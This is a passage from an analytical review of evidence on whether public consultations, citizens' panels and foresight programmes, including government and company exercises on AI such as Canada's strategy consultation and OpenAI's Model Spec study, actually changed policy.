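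An international panel evaluated Hungary's foresight programme three years after it ended. The 62 people who answered its survey thought the most important effects were longer-term thinking and more work across disciplines. They rated the programme's effect on the direction of research, one of its original aims, as quite weak. Yet ideas and sometimes exact passages from the programme's reports appeared in government documents on transport, health, the environment and information technology. The first national strategy for science and innovation, approved in 2007, explicitly referred to the programme's visions.

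Copied passages prove that somebody used the reports, which most evaluations cannot prove, but they are weaker evidence that policy changed. The evaluators thought the material had entered policy partly because a suitable text was available when officials were drafting, and an official with a deadline may copy a paragraph to express something the ministry has already decided. Still, an evaluation that ended in 2001 would have missed the copying. The Swedish and Maltese programmes were evaluated only a year after they ended, and the British programme while it was still running.

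The two reviews disagree about how much Sweden's programme influenced policy, although both rely on the same 2005 evaluation by the consultancy Technopolis. Havas and colleagues found little sign in it that the programme directly influenced political decisions. Cassingena Harper lists a major shift in national research policy, towards applied research, among the programme's impacts. Sweden was preparing a research bill and a national innovation strategy during the same period, so policy could have moved in that direction without the programme. Civil servants told the evaluators that the programme's main report had appeared too late to affect the bill. They also saw it as party-political and had many similar reports to read. Their account makes it more likely that the programme had little direct influence, at least through the report itself.

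Havas and colleagues observe that a minister's close attention makes officials read the results, but can also make the results look partisan or tempt people to reinterpret them to suit the minister. They recommend strong but distant political support, and admit that this is hard to arrange. Ambitious proposals also tend to span several ministries, so no single ministry can carry them out.

### Futur and the German research ministry

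Germany's Futur is the programme in the table that bears most directly on public participation. The research ministry launched it in 2001 to bring non-experts into national research planning. Participants were to develop "lead visions" based on social needs, and the ministry would turn these into priorities for its funding programmes.

A panel of German and international experts evaluated Futur in 2003 and recommended continuing it. The ministry never published the evaluation. According to an account quoted by Cassingena Harper, the panel saw "a potentially significant legitimation for programmes which have emerged from a participative process". The panel also argued that many innovations fail or arrive late because their developers pay too little attention to social factors. It thus praised Futur both for what participants might add and for making programmes easier to defend, and both gave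 the ministry good reason to keep it.

The panel found evidence of an effect on the ministry and its programmes, but it asked for a dedicated budget for the lead visions and more involvement by other ministries and the wider public. In 2004 the ministry set up a fund for research projects based on the visions. Futur ended in 2005. Cassingena Harper describes its impact as modest and the overall verdict as critical, particularly among companies.

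Creating the fund was a traceable decision, and the fund probably would not have existed in that form without Futur. It is much harder to tell whether it paid for research that the ministry would otherwise have ignored, for the same reasons as with CIMULACT. A separate budget can even make it easier for officials to limit the influence of participation, because they can finance the public's topics from it and leave the main programmes unchanged.

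In 2007 the ministry began a new foresight process that concentrated on emerging technologies. Its organisers reported that the ministry had created a department for cooperation between humans and machines as a result. That is a more visible outcome than Futur's, but it is weak evidence about the value of involving non-experts, because the new process built on priorities in the government's existing technology strategy, whereas Futur was meant to bring in priorities from outside.

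### Dutch projects revisited years later

The most detailed long-term follow-up is of participatory backcasting, in which people describe a desirable future and then work backwards to the steps that could lead to it. In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist (2007) returned to three Dutch projects on food and farming five to ten years after they took place. He and his two thesis supervisors later published an article on the research, *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting* (Quist, Thissen and Vergragt, 2011).

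The first project looked for attractive alternatives to meat. The second combined farming with nature, recreation and water management on the same land, and tested this around the town of Winterswijk. Both belonged to a government programme on sustainable technology and ran between 1993 and 1997. The third, on how households could eat more sustainably, was part of an international academic project from 1998 to 2000. All three involved researchers, companies, government bodies and public interest groups. Participants mostly represented organisations, so these were not mini-publics.

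| | Meat alternatives | Shared land use | Household food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project budget | About €2 million | About €2 million | About €200,000 |
| People involved | 100–150 | 100–150 | 40–50 |
| Participants' say over content | Low to moderate for most, high for a small group | Low to moderate for most, high for small groups | High |
| Visions developed | One | One | Three |
| Backing from senior managers | Yes | Yes | No |
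| Largest later activity | €5–10 million of business development | €5–10 million regional programme | Unsuccessful funding proposals |

Quist used documents and about 30 interviews to trace the activities that followed each project, recording who took part, what they did and how much money they raised. The meat project led to a university research programme and to work by several food companies. The land project led to a programme in Winterswijk and similar planning in other regions, and some of its principles entered a regional spatial plan. After the household project, participants wrote proposals for further work, but funders rejected them and the groups disbanded.

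Even the two successes had remained small. Quist describes their results as niches that might be first steps towards changing the food system. The agriculture ministry had stopped actively supporting meat alternatives, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important.

The visions also changed as new partners joined. Companies and campaign groups kept a core idea, such as replacing some meat with good plant-based food, and adapted the rest to their own aims. This helped the ideas survive, but what lasted was partly what the later partners wanted. An evaluation that measured how faithfully people carried out the original vision would find less success than Quist did.

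Quist concluded that follow-up was more likely if a project had one vision, senior backing, energetic individuals who promoted it, and participants who contributed money or substantial working time. He also found that a project did not need to let everyone shape its content. The two successful projects gave a high degree of influence only to small, selected groups, while the household project achieved the least even though its participants had the most say.

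Three projects are too few to establish this, but it suggests that an exercise gets results by giving influence to people who already have resources, which is uncomfortable for advocates of public participation. The two successful projects came from the same government programme and had ten times the budget of the third, so any feature that only those two shared looks like a cause of success. Quist treated an adequate budget as a precondition rather than a cause, but money alone could explain much of the difference. The household project might have lasted if one funder had agreed to support it.

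Later activity does not directly measure a project's influence. The market for vegetarian food was growing anyway, and foreign companies were investing in it. Quist counts a successful product launch by the dairy company Campina among the results of the meat project, but he also lists Campina's arrival among the outside developments that helped it. Government money paid for much of the other follow-up, and ministries had founded the programme behind both successful projects, so to some extent the government was continuing something it had started.

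Quist had worked on the meat project and had run the household project himself. His interviewees included the former manager of the meat project, the former chair of the government programme and one of his own supervisors. These people knew what had happened, but they had reasons to remember their work as worthwhile. The clearest failure Quist reported was his own project, which counts in his favour.

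### What officials say

Emery, Mulder and Frewer (2015), in *Maximizing the Policy Impacts of Public Engagement*, start from the lack of published evidence that public engagement affects science and technology policy. They suggest that engagement may not affect policy, or that nobody may have good procedures for noticing when officials use its results. The second explanation has some support, since the Hungarian reports took years to appear in other documents. But better procedures can also show that engagement failed to affect policy, as they largely did with CIMULACT.

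In a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Dunlop, Kozarev and colleagues (2025) reported that 97% of the public administrations they surveyed in the EU would run a citizen engagement exercise again. The administrations wanted to improve policy, reflect the needs of their communities, and strengthen democracy and legitimacy.

This striking figure does little to show whether the exercises influenced plans or legitimated them. An administration would want to repeat the exercise if good advice had changed its plans, but also if it had used a panel to win support for plans it never meant to change. The survey also covered only administrations that had chosen to engage citizens. Those that had considered it and decided against it might have answered very differently.

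The way the researchers found respondents probably made the answers more favourable. The Joint Research Centre's open call for participants, *Share your input on the impact that your citizen engagement project is having*, asked which impacts had been important and why the initiatives had produced them. People whose projects had achieved nothing could still reply, but the wording did little to encourage them. The call also described the study as a way to support administrations that want to engage citizens, and the Centre itself promotes such work. Völker and Guimarães Pereira studied the Centre's effort to build a network of practitioners and make citizen engagement a lasting part of the Commission's policymaking. Guimarães Pereira is also one of the researchers behind the survey.

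In the survey, administrations often mentioned that citizens were frustrated by the lack of effect on policy, and particularly by how slowly authorities acted on recommendations. Because this reflects badly on the administrations, it is more convincing than their wish to continue. It also fits the Flemish experiment, in which people thought less of a government that had ignored its panel.

Administrations named political commitment and publicity as the biggest contributors to impact. *The use of public engagement for technological innovation*, a study by the research organisation RAND, similarly found that affecting regulation or policy typically requires the support of the right people. Quist also emphasises senior backing. These findings have two possible explanations. Commitment may make officials take unfamiliar advice seriously, or politicians may commit themselves mainly to exercises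 whose results they expect to like. The same doubt applies to the Spanish municipalities, where internal support predicted which proposals succeeded. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases in which a committed politician received unwelcome advice.

The Joint Research Centre's full report, *Making a difference to policy, institutions and society* (Dunlop, Kozarev and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. It describes several indirect ways engagement can affect policy and suggests that people may therefore underestimate engagement's impact. It also reports changes in institutional culture and closer relations between citizens and policymakers.

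The programme evaluations also report mostly indirect effects like these. In Malta, evaluators reported one main policy development, the updated research strategy, and nine kinds of unforeseen effect, ranging from faster learning among policymakers to a foresight exercise about the theatre. In Sweden, nearly everyone enjoyed taking part, and some participants expected their new contacts to help their careers. Weiss's account of how ideas spread gives good reason to expect indirect effects, and they may well be the most common kind. But they are also the easiest to find, because after any large exercise some people will have met, learned something and started something new, and an evaluator who has not decided beforehand what to look for can count all of it.

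Officials may also misremember where an idea came from. Five years later, an official may sincerely credit a memorable workshop over a dull memo, or may claim the idea personally. Interviews are more reliable when they concern a specific change and someone can check the answer against a dated draft. Such a draft can be used to check an official's claim that a report arrived too late, but not a claim that it "informed our thinking".

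Evaluators have sometimes avoided demanding tests for practical reasons. The sponsors of an earlier round of British foresight wanted to measure results with a set of indicators, but settled for a softer evaluation because the participants were unpaid volunteers who might object to scrutiny. Organisers and evaluators also tend to belong to the same small profession. Cassingena Harper worked for Malta's science council and co-wrote the favourable evaluation of the Maltese programme. Her conclusion that the evidence is limited is more credible because she had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of foresight.

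One pilot project in the Maltese programme aimed from the start to get specific changes into the text of the National Development Plan, so an outsider could compare the drafts and see whether it had succeeded. Other programmes could copy this approach. Dunlop and colleagues now advise organisers to begin with the impact they want, which would make such comparisons possible more often.

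## Government consultations and citizens' panels on AI

Governments have consulted the public about AI many times, and researchers have compiled long lists of these exercises. In July 2026, the University of Sheffield and several non-profit organisations launched one such list, the PAVE (Public AI Voice and Engagement) Case Book. It covers more than 80 processes from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries, according to the university's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026).

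These figures measure activity rather than its effects. The case book probably also leans towards exercises that people were pleased with, because Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) invited people who had commissioned, run or researched an exercise to nominate it for a "showcase" of inspiring and good practice. Officials would be unlikely to nominate a panel whose report their ministry had ignored. The organisers are also campaigning for a permanent public role in United Nations talks on AI. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that participation builds legitimacy and gives affected communities a direct role in shaping the rules, but the number of participants is not evidence for either claim.

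*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects and the stages at which people took part. A project could count at several stages. Participation was most common in problem formulation, which means deciding what a system is for (85 projects), and in governance (72). It was much rarer in training models (16) and developing them (9).

Part of this gap exists because the atlas concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian projects, where organisations often use models that someone else has built. A city can ask residents how it should use a finished model, but it's too late for them to shape how the model was trained.

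Mushkani admitted a project to the atlas only if people had a documented way to influence its decisions. That condition is stricter than most lists apply, but meeting it doesn't show that people changed any decisions. The atlas's design includes a category for evidence that input changed decisions, but Mushkani doesn't say how many projects this happened in. Only 29 of the 131 records include an end date, so it is also hard to tell which arrangements lasted. Finding out what governments did with the public's advice on AI still requires examining individual cases.

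### Written consultations in three countries

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined written public consultations by the governments of Australia, the United States and Colombia. They concluded that none of the three had really changed its policy in response.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download and modify | A national roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
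| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Official result | Interim response, January 2024 | Report to the White House, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

In all three consultations, the people who answered had chosen to do so and often knew the subject already. This is a more serious problem than the low participation that Aaronson and Moreno criticise. Each consultation drew responses from far less than 1% of the population, but a citizens' assembly of 100 people includes an even smaller share. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry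 released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the invitation, and one respondent complained of having trouble finding it.

The conclusion that officials did not respond to comments fits Colombia best. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed. It told Moreno that its staff had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant contributions, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The ministry could easily have supported its claim by pointing to a new passage. It also said it had wanted to "validate and enrich" its proposals, and validating a proposal is closer to legitimising it than to letting commenters influence it. However, the ministry had consulted academics and industry before it wrote the draft, so people like those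 who commented in January may already have influenced it.

The American case is harder to judge. The head of the NTIA said that the agency had "listened to concerns", but he did not say which, and Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in its report to show how the comments had shaped it. Yet the report recommended against immediate restrictions on downloadable models, which would have pleased the many anonymous commenters who strongly favoured open systems. A researcher who counted matches between comments and recommendations might record a success where Aaronson and Moreno recorded a failure. Neither result settles whether the comments had any influence, since companies and researchers were making the same case to the government in other ways. The agency clearly failed to explain how it used the comments, but they could still have influenced it.

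Aaronson and Moreno's own evidence on Australia partly contradicts their verdict. They report that the government's interim response linked public concerns to specific measures and answered suggestions from particular submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce and an anonymous individual. Officials also explained how the feedback had led them to create a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. If that explanation is accurate, the consultation influenced at least one decision.

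Setting up the expert group was a small decision, though. The group cost the government little and lasted only until September 2024, and a government preparing rules for AI would probably have wanted expert advice anyway. The government was also under strong pressure from elsewhere. While the consultation was open, a royal commission published its report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Ministers could have learned from Robodebt that automated decisions can cause a scandal, even without the consultation's 510 submissions.

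The government later went further, proposing mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI in September 2024. These would have imposed real costs on companies. But its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead. Counting adopted proposals at the end of 2024 would therefore have given a more promising result than counting them now, even though the consultation was the same.

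Fewer than one in three people surveyed in 2023 thought their government would adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*. Such low expectations may protect governments from the backlash that the Flemish experiment found when a government ignored a panel, because people who never expected to be heard feel less cheated. But that protection would also give ministers less reason to act on unwelcome advice.

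### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

Canada's consultation drew far more replies. In October 2025 its industry department, ISED, spent 30 days asking the public about a new national AI strategy. More than 11,000 people gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, and a task force of 28 experts wrote 32 reports. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025 but didn't publish it until June 2026.

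The questions favoured people who wanted more AI. The Government of Canada says it asked how it could speed up safe adoption, help Canadian AI companies grow, strengthen computing infrastructure, and build public trust and skills. Someone who thought schools should keep AI out of classrooms could say so only in answer to a question about how to improve AI education and skills.

Many people did object. Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, sorted nearly 2,500 English-language responses on education into nine groups by content. Three groups, with about a third of the responses, consisted mainly of scepticism about AI in education, criticism of educational technology, or opposition to AI in society. These descriptions are approximate, because a language model named each group from ten typical responses.

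### What the official summary left out

ISED used several AI models to sort the answers into themes, and staff checked the results at several stages. According to BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the department also paraphrased or directly copied some of the models' output in its public summary. Using the models saved months of work, but their output also influenced which views a minister would see.

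The summary did not give the number of people who held each view. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, tried to estimate this by counting keywords. Its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reported that 35.6% of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6% mentioned harms. These figures are only a rough guide, because a keyword count doesn't distinguish people who wrote "ethical" out of worry about AI from those who wrote it as praise. They also describe only the people who replied, 35% of whom worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity. Still, they suggest that respondents were divided. The minister's office did not explain how the department had weighted their views.

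Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tested the summary more formally. A language model converted each response, and each of the six summary sentences on a topic, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The coverage of response *i* is its similarity to the closest summary sentence:

*c*(*i*) = max over *j* of cos(*e*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

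Here *e*ᵢ represents the response, *s*ⱼ represents summary sentence *j*, and the cosine is higher when two texts are more alike. Mahajan counted a response as excluded if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average.

By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% of those on safety and trust. These totals mean very little. In any bell-shaped set of scores, about 16% fall more than one standard deviation below the average, so a perfectly fair summary could produce the same result.

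Some groups' responses were excluded far more often than others'. In Mahajan's first version, the summary excluded 79% of the group that criticised educational technology and none of the group that wrote about workforce skills. On safety and trust, it excluded 88% of the group that distrusted both the technology and its oversight. The critics may have scored low partly because of how they wrote, since a short, angry reply shares few words with official prose even when both make the same point. Mahajan found that both length and style affected coverage.

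The first version also reported that the official summaries did worse than sets of randomly chosen responses. A later abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, dropped that result. The official summaries had higher average coverage than random text of the same length, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the language model. Coverage of critical views was still low, and Mahajan showed that summaries no longer than the official ones could have covered the responses better. These results suggest that the official summaries were somewhat useful but represented people who doubted the premises of AI policy less well than people who wanted to improve it.

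The department treated its experts' disagreements in much the same way. In *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), the law professor Michael Geist compared the official summary with the 32 expert reports, which the government had published in full. He found that the experts agreed on the need for trust but not on regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt Canadian companies. The summary presented trust as a settled aim and left out most of this dispute. Geist used chatbots to summarise the reports, so his comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the government's summary, but anyone can check it against the originals.

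Smoothing over objections in a summary makes the public less likely to influence policy, because officials can't be persuaded by objections they never read. It also makes it easier for a minister to claim to be following public advice, because the advice seems to point in one direction. This can happen without bad intent, since anyone who has to reduce thousands of answers to six sentences will be tempted to keep the answers that sound like policy.

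### What reached the Canadian strategy

In the foreword to *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026), Solomon wrote that the strategy "reflects their voices, their concerns, and their ambitions for our country". Several of its measures match themes from the consultation, but most of those measures had origins that predate it.

| Theme in the consultation summary | Measure in the strategy | What Canada already had |
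|---|---|---|
| Canadian-controlled computing | A supercomputer by 2031 | A national strategy for AI computing |
| Privacy | A modernised consumer privacy law | A privacy bill that lapsed in early 2025 |
| Public understanding of AI | Free basic training for everyone | Courses run by a national AI institute |
| Risk-based certification | A "Canada Trusted AI" certification programme | A programme for developing AI standards |

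Uptake was considerable, but the evidence of influence is weak. The certification programme is the strongest candidate for influence because respondents had asked for that specific measure. But its stated purpose is to help people identify trustworthy products, and respondents had also wanted strong oversight and enforcement. Before crediting the consultation for the programme, a researcher would need to find an ISED plan from before October 2025 that did not include the programme.

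The strategy reported that 34% of Canadians thought AI was good for society and 36% thought it was harmful, but it treated distrust mainly as an obstacle to adoption. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and it reasons that people must trust AI before they will use it. This resembles the approach Wynne criticised, in which officials treat public mistrust as a problem to fix. A respondent who thought Canada was adopting AI too quickly would find that concern treated as a reason to reassure them so that adoption could continue.

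Ha (2026), in *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*, reported that the plan contained little on safety, a subject on which respondents had been especially vocal. The government has also held a consultation on transparency. The Government of Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* refers to the October 2025 exercise, so the public's request for transparency may have helped put the subject on the agenda, though no rule has followed so far.

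The exercise did not satisfy organised critics. Human rights groups objected to the task force's lack of diversity, BetaKit reported. In January 2026, civil society groups launched a rival "People's Consultation on AI". They complained that industry dominated the task force and that 30 days was too short for the people most affected by AI, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI* (2026). Their consultation drew 65 submissions, as Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* reported. That is far fewer than the government's 11,000, although a single submission can represent a large organisation. The dispute is weak evidence of what other Canadians thought, since most had probably never heard of either exercise.

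### Panels in Britain and Belgium

A citizens' panel avoids some of these problems, but it still needs someone with a decision to make. Two European panels met close to major decisions on AI, but neither was in a good position to affect them.

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, brought together a small People's Panel on AI to follow public events held around the summit. The panel's members questioned what they heard and wrote recommendations. But governments issued their joint declaration on the summit's first day, before the panel had finished, and no government had promised to respond to the panel.

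Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* concludes that the panel demonstrated the "feasibility, utility and value" of such reviews, and argues for including them in future summits. The panel is good evidence of feasibility, but its usefulness to policymakers is less clear because the organisers' summary does not identify a decision that it affected. Similarly, the 2008 American forum on human enhancement showed that its format could work but did not test whether it could change policy. The panel also did little to legitimate the summit, since the government had not commissioned it and could hardly present it as public approval.

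Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its government invited 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI in Europe. The panel met over three weekends between February and April. The EU's AI Act, the most important European decision on AI, was almost complete when the panel began. Negotiators had agreed on its content in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved it in March, while the panel was still meeting.

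The panel's advice was meant to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years, which national leaders adopted that June. Any influence the advice had is very hard to detect, because the leaders' document was short and general and had to satisfy 27 governments. If citizens asked for AI that people can trust and the leaders promised to support innovation and protect rights, the similarity would be weak evidence of influence, since almost any group of Europeans might have asked for the same thing. The European Commission's panel on virtual worlds, by contrast, informed a strategy on the same technology.

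The Belgian panel could still have changed how officials thought about AI, or made them more willing to hold similar panels. Interviews with the officials who received its report would be the best way to find out. Without those interviews, the case is evidence only that a government was willing to hear from a panel when doing so committed it to very little.

### A county decides how to use AI

In 2025 a local radio station reported that some governments in Washington State were using AI without clear policies. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, then asked 40 randomly selected residents how its own government should use the technology. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they met over three weekends and discussed bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental effects of data centres, and ways AI could improve county services. They considered more than 50 proposals and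 approved 35.

The members turned down or failed to agree on at least 15 proposals, and together they spent more than 1,000 hours on the work, or about 25 hours each. This does not establish that the county will act on their advice. New America listed county officials among the speakers for a public event about the assembly in November 2026, which suggests that they took an interest, but its announcement does not name any recommendation that the county has adopted.

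The conditions for influence are better than in Britain or Belgium because a county can write rules for its own staff without waiting for a national law, and can easily change them if they work badly. The experience of Spanish councils suggests that the county will adopt only some of the recommendations, starting with those that cost little and that its staff already support. For example, a recommendation to train employees is probably more likely to be adopted than one to stop using a system the county has already paid for.

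The county could also make the assembly's influence unusually easy to measure by publishing any AI rules it drafted before the residents met and by responding to each of the 35 recommendations.

### Taiwan's two deliberations

Taiwan has consulted the public on both broad and narrow questions about AI, with very different results. In 2023 its digital ministry commissioned a university centre to hold Alignment Assemblies on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The organisers first used Polis, an online tool in which people submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups people who voted alike, which shows where the groups disagree and which statements have support across them. According to Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*, 403 people cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements.

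The organisers used the results to plan two workshops on six subjects, including government use of AI, new laws, intellectual property and education. Most participants had professional experience with new technologies, so the workshops were not mini-publics. Their discussions included how to share the gains from automation and how to support workers in fields such as design and translation.

Participedia describes the outcome as broad aims, such as more training and clearer regulation, and does not link any of them to a law or budget. It also calls the process "a legitimate and essential basis for the government's future actions". That claims legitimacy for decisions the government had not yet made, so participants could not know what they would be helping to justify.

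The second deliberation, in March 2024, was about fraudulent online advertising. Criminals were using deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images and videos, to make well-known people appear to recommend fake investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and about 450 of the people who volunteered discussed possible remedies in small online groups. They supported requiring platforms to check advertisers' identities and holding platforms responsible when they failed to act.

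The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill soon afterwards, in May, and the legislature passed it in July. The law requires large advertising platforms to verify advertisers, disclose who paid for an advertisement and whether it uses deepfakes, and remove fraudulent advertisements when the authorities notify them. The proposals therefore became binding duties on powerful companies, and few other public exercises on AI have had a similar result.

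It is less certain that the participants caused this. Taiwan had already changed its securities law in 2023 so that online investment advertisements had to identify the people behind them, and platforms that broke the rules could be liable for some of the losses. The central idea therefore existed before the deliberation. The cabinet also approved its long and detailed bill less than two months after the deliberation, so officials had probably written much of it beforehand. Heavy losses to fraud and complaints from celebrities whose faces had appeared in the advertisements gave the government strong reasons to act anyway.

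The participants may have influenced how far the law went. The 2023 rules covered investment advertisements, while the 2024 law covered a much wider range of online advertising and added the duty to disclose deepfakes. Evidence that citizens supported tough rules could also have helped ministers resist objections from the platforms. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has presented the law as a result of the deliberation. Tang knew the process well but had also promoted it, so this testimony needs the same caution as the CIMULACT organisers' evaluation of their own project.

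The government also risked little by consulting citizens, because hardly anyone likes fraudulent advertisements and most of the cost of the new duties would fall on foreign companies. Ministers could be fairly confident that a random group of citizens would support action against scams, much as the officials in New Haven could expect residents to vote for a health clinic. That support was useful for legitimizing the bill, whether or not the panel changed its contents. Comparing the bill with the ministry's draft from February 2024 would be the best test of whether it did. If that draft had no general duty to verify advertisers or disclose deepfakes, Taiwan would offer the strongest evidence so far that a citizens' panel changed a law on AI.

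## Public input exercises run by AI companies

Companies that build AI models write many of the rules for them. Their staff decide whether a chatbot will draft a campaign speech or argue with a conspiracy theorist, and they can change these decisions without waiting for legislation. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, reviewed the purpose, design and outcomes of projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. Such a project could change a company's published rules, how a model behaves, or the product people use. One of these can change without the others, because a company may publish a rule before its models follow it, or train a model that it never releases.

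### OpenAI's grants and early surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, invited proposals for democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. Some teams built tools for video discussions or crowdsourced audits of models. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR* reports that the teams soon found that public opinion could shift from one day to the next, and that they struggled to reach people across digital and cultural divides.

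OpenAI said at the outset that the experiments would not bind its decisions, so the grants tested methods of consulting people and left open whether OpenAI would do what people asked. Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* (2024) reported that the company formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work when the programme ended. Creating the team changed the company's organisation but did not in itself change what any model would do.

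OpenAI also agreed to be the "committed audience" for a survey in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group that later worked on Taiwan's assemblies, asked about 1,000 Americans to submit and rank statements about what would make AI safe for the public. According to Democracy Technologies, one of the two most popular statements called for sufficient regulation, and worries about too much regulation came last. OpenAI replied that it would pursue research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but named no specific steps.

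### Ranking answers against the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Its *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a later, fuller attempt that traced public opinion through to edits in the Spec.

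About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in OpenAI's exercise, a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranking four possible responses to each prompt and explaining their choices. OpenAI had one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and then compared the model's rankings with the participants'. The participants did not review the Spec itself.

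The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random rankings would agree half the time if OpenAI compared the responses in pairs. It would also help to know how often participants agreed with one another, since 80% might be close to the most that any single set of rules could achieve. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

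The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To draft proposals from the largest gaps between the rankings, OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns, suggest new wording and check whether it brought the rankings closer together. A researcher also read the material and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher realised, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed. Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, a check that the CIVISTI visioning project had included.

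Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same main decisions.

| Subject | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clarified that the Spec allows it, whatever the party, politician or campaign | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, despite support from many participants | Risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
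| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, despite support from many participants | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The participants' input led to the adopted edit but had little influence on the Spec's principles. OpenAI calls a change a "clarification" when it fits the Spec's existing principles, so by that definition the participants had asked for something the Spec already supported. The edit could still affect users if models had been refusing requests such as writing a speech for a named candidate.

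OpenAI had a reasonable argument against tailored political content. A person who judges one persuasive message at a time can't see the effect of a campaign that sends a million different ones. The decision on erotica is harder to assess because, as OwnYourAI notes, OpenAI had already intended to allow it. If the company does so later, that will be weak evidence that the survey was responsible.

Both of these proposals would have made the models more permissive. The study therefore does not test whether OpenAI would accept a restriction that drove customers away, and participants had little opportunity to ask for one because they could only react to prompts and responses that OpenAI had prepared. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's higher-ranking rules. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers cannot override the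 highest rules but can override the defaults below them. Public input is therefore most likely to change settings that people could already change for themselves. Defaults still matter because many users will never change them, but they are the part of the Spec where changes require the smallest concession from OpenAI.

In the same 2026 account, OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes to the Spec because of public feedback, some of it from deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. It did not say which exercises led to which changes or describe a new round of the 2025 study, though it said it was still investing in the approach. Staff from across the company approve the Spec's final text.

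OpenAI has nevertheless given outsiders more evidence than most of the governments in earlier cases did. It released the survey data and publishes successive versions of the Spec, so anyone can check whether participants had asked for a given change. It also publishes tests of how well its models comply with the Spec, which matter because, as OpenAI admits, training can lag behind the text.

### How Americans' votes became training principles

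Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried a more direct way of using public opinion to shape a model's behaviour. Its training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written set of principles called a constitution. A model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers then use many such choices to train a model to produce the preferred kind of response. Anthropic's staff had put together the original constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project created another one from the views of 1,002 Americans.

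The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. But the organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in a pilot. Participants used Polis, the online voting tool that Taiwan's organisers also used, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements. They did not discuss the statements, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a mini-public.

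| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Submission by participants | 1,127 statements |
| Moderation | 275 statements |
| Selection by level of agreement | 95 distinct ideas |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles |

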